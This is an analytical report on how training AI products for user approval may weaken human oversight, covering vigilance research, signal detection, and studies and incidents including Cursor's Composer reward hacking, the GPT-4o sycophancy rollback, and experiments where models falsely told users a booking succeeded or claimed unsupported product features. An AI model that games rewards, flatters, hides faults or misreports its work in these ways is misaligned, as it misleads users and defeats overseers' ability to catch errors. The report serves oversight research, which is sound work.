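# How engagement-optimised AI features erode the attention that human oversight depends on

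## What does an overseer's attention do, and how could a pleasing AI product weaken it?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, noticing when it goes wrong, and stopping or correcting it. Governments and companies rely on oversight as a safeguard, sometimes as the last one, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat it as a deliberate activity and judge its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In a hospital, the overseer might be a senior radiologist who audits reports written with an AI tool. With a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks itself by running code, editing files or browsing the web), the overseer is usually the user.

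Companies also have reasons to please that user. An engagement-optimised product is one that its maker has trained, selected or designed to raise use, retention or user approval. The hypothesis is that such tuning has the unintended side effect of making the user less attentive to the system's mistakes. To test this, we first have to say what that attention is for.

### Notice, inspect, judge, intervene

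An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, inspect it, judge whether it is a fault, and intervene. In early 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked the user by default for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer has asked for read-only access to billing data. After forty of these permission prompts for routine commands, the developer sees one that would give the agent a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. This mismatch between the request and the role occurred at Anthropic, where an automated check caught it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

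The developer would have to notice that the forty-first prompt differs from the others, probably while thinking about the program rather than permissions. To inspect it, they would have to find out what the role allows, which its name may not reveal. To judge it, they would have to remember the original request and compare the role with it. To intervene, they would have to refuse and ask for a narrower role, which holds up the work. A lapse at any of these steps lets the command through.

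Inspecting the work of AI agents can take a surprising amount of effort. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

Attention is not enough, however. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Inattention mainly damages detection. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects, which pass the visible checks and show only on closer inspection. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed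 the defect, and others had evidence of it but misread it. These participants were looking for faults, so missing one does not prove inattention.

### Approving each action and watching a stream

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve, or can veto, what a system does, and these two roles demand different kinds of attention. A permission prompt halts the work and shows the overseer one item, so they never have to decide when to look, but after many prompts they may approve out of habit. An overseer who watches a running agent has to decide when to step in, because the work continues and nothing marks the moment that matters. The hard part is noticing a mistake, and by the time the overseer does, the agent may have built several further steps on it.

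As developers gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a fault. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The count also leaves out faults that passed without an interruption. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and will "just check in when I need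 to". The safety of this habit depends on how he knows when a session needs checking.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well an overseer detects faults. The catch rate is the share of real faults that the overseer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. An overseer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would find 8 of the faults and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 sound outputs. Only about one flag in seven would point to a real fault, which partly explains why careful checking can feel like wasted effort.

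Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, explains that a 99% catch rate with a 58% false alarm rate means almost no faults get past, but more than half of the correct recommendations are rejected.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates two reasons why a catch rate might fall. One is sensitivity, or how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Its usual measure is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The other is the decision threshold, or how much evidence the overseer needs before calling something a fault. Here are three overseers facing the same 1,000 outputs:

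| Overseer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faults found (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 990) | Outputs approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Reads everything, but wants much stronger evidence | 40% | 0.3% | 4 | 3 | 99% | 2.5 |
| Waves half through unread | 40% | 2.5% | 4 | 25 | 97% | 1.7 |

The overseer with the high threshold for flagging faults and the one who skips half the outputs each miss six faults. Telling the first that false alarms do little harm might help, but the same advice would not help the second catch faults in outputs they never read.

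The table also shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of attention. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and concluded that many of them click by reflex. The overseer who skips half the outputs approves 97%, but so would one who read everything, caught 80% of the faults and flagged only 2% of the sound outputs. Anthropic's comparison with plans is better evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Even this is ambiguous, because users can object to a plan's scope or to matters of taste, while a routine command mostly gives them no such reason to object. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing where the faults are, which in practice means planting them.

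### Three different lapses

Researchers use three easily confused terms for lapses of oversight. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting events the longer they watch. It occurs in tasks where important events are rare, and most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving. It does not depend on trusting the system, so even a guard who expects a break-in every night can suffer from it.

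Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. It can occur without a long stretch of monitoring. A developer who starts fresh in the morning may still not open an agent's changes because last month's were fine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the person's other tasks, which may be rational when the system is very reliable. This makes complacency hard to establish. Inferring it from a missed error is close to circular, so a researcher needs a standard for how much checking was warranted.

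Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a person to take a wrong action because the system advised it, or to miss a necessary one because the system raised no alarm. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* finds both errors among pilots in the early days of the autopilot. The developer shows the same bias when they read the agent's note that a command only clears temporary files and approve the command based on that note.

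*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Time on watch and idleness also tend to occur together, but Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between the events they had to judge. After longer gaps they responded more slowly, and their eyes had moved around the display less. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. Accuracy stayed near 90% throughout, but the analysis left out trials without a response, about a tenth of the total, so the figure reflects how well they judged events more than whether they noticed them.

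### What engagement optimisation covers

People use the phrase for at least three practices. One is training on approval signals, in which a company treats user behaviour such as ratings, accepted edits or return visits as a measure of quality and trains the model to write in ways that get more of it.

A product can also reduce an overseer's attention by removing interruptions, which gives the user fewer occasions to check the model even if the model itself hasn't changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate choice by its developer and does not simply follow from its capability. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", where an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer prompts. Anthropic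 says users don't want to be interrupted, but it also defends the change on safety grounds, reporting that in its tests the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. If that holds in ordinary use, removing the prompts reduces harm as well as human attention. Anthropic also reports that business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that someone then has to review.

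The remaining practice is adding features that entertain or prolong use, such as a playful persona, a streak counter or a suggestion for what to ask next. These features give the user something else to attend to, even if the quality of the work and the number of checks stay the same.

### Three routes to weaker oversight

If engagement optimisation does erode oversight, it could do so by three routes. The overseer may feel less need to check because the product is agreeable and fluent and sounds confident. The product may ask for checks less often, or present them as a formality. Or something more interesting than the agent's log may distract the overseer. Some of the three practices may act by more than one route. A friendly persona might both lower the felt need to check and distract the overseer, and a product that seldom asks for approval may give the impression that approval is seldom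 necessary. The routes can also compound, because a person whose vigilance has already dropped is more open to distraction, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*.

Each route needs its own evidence. To test the felt need to check, an experimenter would compare two versions of an assistant that make the same faults at the same rate and differ only in how far their makers tuned them to please. The experimenter would measure what people do (whether they open the file, run a test or look up the source) along with both detection rates. Questionnaires about trust would not settle the question. The fault rates need to be equal because a tuned product may in fact be better, and checking a better product less is not complacency.

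The effect of making fewer requests to the overseer should be judged over whole sessions. Fewer requests might mean fewer chances to catch a fault, or they might leave the overseer with enough patience to read the ones that remain. Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs deliberate points of friction, but they consider where to put them without overwhelming people to be an open design problem. Researchers could test the effect by planting the same faults in sessions with many requests and sessions with few, then counting how many faults remained uncaught at the end.

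To test whether a feature distracts overseers, an experimenter needs to switch it on and off, record where people look, and run sessions long enough for them to get bored. The sessions need to be long because the feature could have the opposite effect during a dull task, when a little entertainment might keep an overseer awake.

Evidence for one of these links would not establish the whole chain. That would take an experiment that varied the engagement tuning itself and then tracked how well people detected faults over time, and no such experiment is known.

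### A side effect, or deception?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that treating approval as success can weaken oversight without anyone intending it. This can happen even when the model isn't trying to avoid scrutiny. Deliberate deception is a different problem, in which an agent hides a failure, for instance by fabricating a file it could not find. One rough way to tell the two apart is to give the same material to a rested reviewer with plenty of time. If the reviewer finds the fault quickly, it was visible all along and the first overseer probably wasn't paying enough attention. If the record itself is false, studying it more closely may not help, and the overseer needs independent evidence of what the agent did.

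The test gives a less clear result when training on approval has shaped the record. A model that was rated highly for confident, tidy summaries may leave out awkward details without aiming to conceal them. An overseer who reads only the summary is then missing information as well as paying too little attention.

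## What does training on user approval teach a model to show its overseer?

A language model will learn to write confident, tidy summaries if its developer scores summaries by how much people like them and rewards the model for high scores. Oversight depends on how much of the work those people have checked before they approve it.

### How approval becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a rater comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points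 means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model until it writes responses that score highly. Nobody reads most of these responses, so if the raters were biased towards long answers or a confident tone, the language model can learn to exploit that bias.

Users' reactions cost less to collect than paid raters' judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but those who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Meta then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a heavy weight by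 28%. Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

The main change was a more cheerful tone. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the heavily tuned version started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes several times in a row. Repeated goodbyes may earn more hearts but cut conversations short, so approval and time spent don't always rise together.

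Code editors get a more plentiful signal from whether the programmer accepts the code. The AI code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* illustrates the feature's reward with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25%.

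Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This benefits attention because programmers have fewer bad suggestions to read and dismiss. But a programmer can accept a suggestion before running the code, so a wrong suggestion that looks right can get the same 0.75 reward as a correct one.

A developer can also select for user approval without training on it. In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that users rate higher or return to more often. Each test settles only one choice, so it applies much weaker pressure than a reward computed on millions of responses. But the test comes last, and the developer may follow its result even if every earlier measurement favoured the other version.

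### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on the responses of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company does this because it finds a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor releases a version of Composer, records how people respond, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor trains each version almost entirely on reactions to that version's own work, which lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

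In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are modest improvements in things users care about, but both measures depend on what users notice. A user who doesn't notice a defect in an edit leaves it in the code and doesn't complain. Both measures would therefore improve if Composer made fewer mistakes or if its mistakes became harder to spot. Composer's response time also fell by 10.3% in the test, which may have made some users happier by itself.

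Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded example wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. A user could easily have mistaken this for diligence. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

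Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument is good for faults that get in the user's way, such as a broken tool call or a string of needless questions, but weaker for faults that users don't notice. By Cursor's own account, it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, when it saw the edit rate fall. A fault that users don't notice may produce neither a complaint nor an odd statistic until it causes trouble.

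### Why approval can favour the worse model

Suppose that users approve all correct work, and approve faulty work whenever they miss the fault. Then:

approval = P(correct) + P(wrong) × P(fault missed)

Here are two models under this rule:

| Model | Correct | Share of faults missed | Approval | Faulty outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 86% | 6% |
| B | 78% | 60% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

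A developer who selects on approval will pick model B, even though it is less accurate and users miss more than twice as many of its faults. Even a model that is right only 65% of the time would match A's approval if users missed 60% of its faults.

Rewriting the formula as approval = 1 − P(wrong) × P(fault caught) shows why. Only the faults that users catch lower the score. A developer could raise model A's approval to 93% by halving either the number of faults or the share that users catch. Faulty outputs that users approved would make up 3% of all outputs in the first case and 13% in the second.

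Even careful users may miss a fault if the model has made it hard to see, so approval training could raise the share of missed faults without changing how attentive users are. The developer's data are the same when users miss a fault because they didn't look.

Attention does affect how strongly training rewards accuracy. Because real users sometimes reject sound work, each extra percentage point of correctness raises approval by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. The gain is 0.75 points (80% minus 5%) for the overseer in the earlier table who reads everything, but only 0.375 for the one who approves half the outputs unread. Users who check less would therefore train their assistants less strongly to be right. This could make a loss of oversight self-reinforcing, although that is a deduction from the formula and nobody has shown it happening in a product.

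### What would reverse the ranking

The example assumes that model B's faults are harder to notice than model A's. If users missed the same share of both models' faults, and noticed at least some, the more accurate model would always get more approval. In some work faults are hard to hide, as when a program crashes when the user runs it, and approval is then close to a measure of correctness. It is an empirical question whether training more readily reduces a model's faults or makes them less noticeable.

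It also helps if the developer counts missed faults as failures when they are discovered later. In the example, though, model A overtakes model B only if more than about 72% of the missed faults are eventually discovered. The developer also has to trace each fault to the response that caused it. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. With a new version every five hours, a bug that a user discovers a month later could come from a model more than a hundred versions old.

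Expert raters with enough time would miss fewer faults. If they missed 10% of A's and 15% of B's, A would win by 82% to 81.3%. The margin is small because the experts still find B's faults somewhat harder to see. The result also depends on the experts judging whether the work is correct, which developers do not always ask them to do.

### Experiments on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether RLHF makes faults harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements, and those judging programs could run them and write their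 own tests.

After RLHF, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setting, but the work was barely more correct. On question answering, with a reward model built for the task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but in the formula above it is the share of faults missed.

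The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs had more tangled code and passed every test the evaluators wrote. These results support the idea that training can make faults harder to catch, but give no evidence that it makes people pay less attention.

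Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. On the question-answering task, the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and capped the model's output at 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

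They then reran one of the three settings, question answering with a general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. When they gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, since people with little time cannot check a long text either. But their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the setup as ordinary practice.

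In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the two settings that produced the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. But when they kept the newer model and took the story away again, the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, even though accuracy stayed near chance. Some of the difference must therefore come from the model or the prompting. They accept the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

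I would not, then, treat Wen and colleagues' figures as an estimate of what normal RLHF does.

The human judgements are still valid measurements of those particular models, and the bug is consistent with the figures. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones does not reward accuracy, so training can only improve persuasiveness. With the passage restored, the reward model rewarded accuracy, and the trained model became more accurate. An overseer who approves an agent's work from its summary, without opening the files, is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage.

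### When the user cannot see the facts

In many products, the user lacks the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer who can see only the price of each product. The customer asks for a particular feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unclear.

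Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the models had no information about whether a product had a feature, they claimed that it did in 84.5% of responses after training, up from 20.9% before. When the information showed that the feature was absent, they claimed that the product had it in 67.9% of responses, up from 11.8%. The association between the facts given to the models and their claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

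This makes a "yes" almost useless to a customer. The three situations were equally common in the test, so before training about 73% of the claims that a product had the feature were backed by the facts. After training, only 39% were, little better than the one in three a customer would get by assuming every product had the feature.

Liang and colleagues estimated what the models "believed" from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than the claims, so confusion alone doesn't explain the change in the claims. This is worrying for oversight because the system still contained the information the user needed, but training had weakened the link between that information and what the user was told. However, the customer in the experiment had no way to check the claims, and another language model classified them, so the experiment doesn't measure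 how many faults a person with access to the facts would miss.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

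Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder for an overseer to catch, since the user may never learn that a booking failed. In separate therapy-like conversations, the model learned to behave harmfully towards the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so and normally towards everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

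No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce when feedback is easy to exploit, but not how often it does so in deployed products.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

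OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

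Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's automated evaluations looked good, though none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, an account of a New York Times investigation, adds that this version won its A/B tests because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

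This case supports both sides of the argument about real users. Public complaints exposed the problem within days, which supports Cursor's point. But users in the A/B test had approved of the same model, and the complaints were about flattery so heavy that people made fun of it. A milder version might have passed the test and stayed in use. This episode doesn't show whether a warmer or more flattering assistant also makes people check its work less.

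### What developers have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This gives the expert testers the power they lacked in April.

Meta's published methods also give user reactions a smaller role than the hearts had in 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried to predict several user behaviours, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and kept two of the user signals, which it used only to help select training examples.

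This guards more against noise than against missed faults, because the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Meta also judged each release by a seven-day A/B test on engagement. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which won over 70% of comparisons under Meta's reward model even though real engagement fell. One visible symptom was its heavy use of emojis. Real users exposed a bad reward, as Cursor would predict, but the fault they exposed was version 12's failure to engage them.

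By version 7, the last before the public launch, the model scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, against 68.0% for the Llama model that Nie and colleagues use as the baseline. Training a model for casual chat may reduce its mathematical skill whatever the reward, so the lower score does not prove that engagement tuning caused the loss. Still, people chatting with an invented character have little reason to notice such a loss, and an engagement test would be unlikely to reveal it.

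Coding models are easier to check because a developer can run the code. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments remain the main way to train models like Composer, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. User reactions only supplement these other sources of reward, which should limit how much a model can gain by merely looking right. However, this protection depends on the quality of the tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each programming problem, and it learned to write programs that passed easy tests.

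Researchers are also trying to use later evidence. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several time periods, instead of a single reaction. A developer could then penalise a change that wins immediate approval but also predicts something unwelcome later. The behaviours useful to an overseer would be those that reveal a missed fault, such as a programmer undoing an accepted edit a week later.

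Cursor expects its feedback to become slower as agents work for hours before returning to the user. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that make the result visibly fail, but it could make silent defects harder to catch, since the user will have more work to inspect at once and will have seen less of how the agent did it.

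## Why does detection fall when people watch for rare faults?

The better an AI system is, the more rarely its overseer will see a fault. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

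### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report this. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred.

Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance to its original level.

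Mackworth also tried two ways of making people more alert. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, but improved sharply an hour into the session, when they received their only message, which encouraged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

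The telephone message both interrupted people and encouraged them, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The danger-zone warning failed, which suggests that the interruption mattered more. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, also count the message as an interruption. They add that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Reminding an overseer that the job is important may help much less.

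### How large the decline is, and how fast

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 experiments on simple visual signals and found that detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, less than earlier reviewers had implied. Half of the drop came in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Many experiments found larger drops, especially when people had to follow a moving pointer, but about as many found smaller ones.

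Teichner thought the evidence was poor. Few experimenters had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from each experiment's first half hour as the starting point. This could exaggerate the loss in detection, because later scores tend to look worse when compared with the highest of several noisy ones. It could also understate the loss if detection had already dropped before the first score.

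The decline can be much faster. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images stay on screen for 800 milliseconds and people have to spot the few that stay for 1,120. Detection drops within three minutes.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss more signals when the signals are faint, brief, or appear at unpredictable times or places. The rate of ordinary events has a particularly strong effect. When events come faster, people detect fewer of the signals among them, and their detection usually falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An AI system that produces more work per hour could therefore be harder to oversee even if its fault rate doesn't change.

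The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. An overseer whose catch rate holds steady may therefore have had a poor catch rate from the start.

These curves are averages over many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve that fits the group. A manager who relieves every overseer after 30 minutes will be too late for some and too early for others.

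### Why a lower catch rate need not mean poorer sight

Suppose every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. For sound outputs, this evidence is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty outputs, the mean is d′, the overseer's sensitivity. The overseer flags any output whose evidence exceeds their decision threshold.

The overseer described earlier, who reads everything, catches 80% of the faults and flags 5% of the sound outputs. Their threshold is 1.64, which makes their d′ 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If they raise the threshold to 2.5, the middle of the curve for faulty outputs, their sensitivity stays the same, but they catch only half the faults and flag only about 0.6% of the sound outputs.

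The catch rate could also fall to 50% because the overseer's sensitivity got worse, or because they stopped looking at some of the outputs. Here are the results for 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty:

| What changed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faults found | Sound outputs flagged | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Stricter threshold | 50% | 0.6% | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
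| Weaker sensitivity | 50% | 5% | 5 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Three outputs in eight go unread | 50% | 3.1% | 5 | 31 | 1.9 |

The catch rate alone can't show whether people have adopted a stricter threshold for reporting faults or become less sensitive to them. The false alarm rate would show which, but people raise very few false alarms in most vigilance experiments. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50% catch rate and a 0.6% false alarm rate, and checks 200 fault-free outputs an hour. They will raise about one false alarm an hour. If their catch rate then drops to 20%, a stricter threshold would mean no expected false alarms in the next hour, while weaker sensitivity would still mean about one. An hour of data is too little to distinguish the two. Skinner and Giesbrecht therefore want experimenters to use tasks that produce more false alarms.

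Partly for this reason, researchers have disagreed since 1963 about the decline. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that thresholds became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, a meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues of 138 conditions from 42 studies found that the loss was much more widespread. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

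In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss of sensitivity was an illusion caused by the shortage of false alarms. They asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs. These tempting wrong answers were as common as the right ones and produced enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared the four-legged animals with the tempting wrong answers alone. People had become more cautious about reporting a word. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated the study in a laboratory and found similar declines in performance, but only partial support for the original findings. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of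 task.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani measured lapses separately by varying how strong the signals were. Someone who has stopped looking will miss even the most obvious signals, which a person who has only become less sensitive would still notice. Their study found evidence of stricter thresholds, weaker sensitivity and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method have confirmed only the stricter thresholds and the lapses.

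Attention lapses matter most for engagement-optimised products, because these products could plausibly cause more of them by offering something more interesting to look at. A stricter threshold for reporting faults probably results from the rarity of faults instead.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Before a vigilance experiment, people usually get a short practice session in which signals are much more frequent than in the real task. They may therefore start out expecting too many signals, and become more reluctant to report one as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this explanation. Part of the decline in detection may therefore come from learning rather than fatigue.

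An overseer who wanted to keep the total cost of errors down would do the same. The best rule is to flag an output when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > (odds against a fault) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

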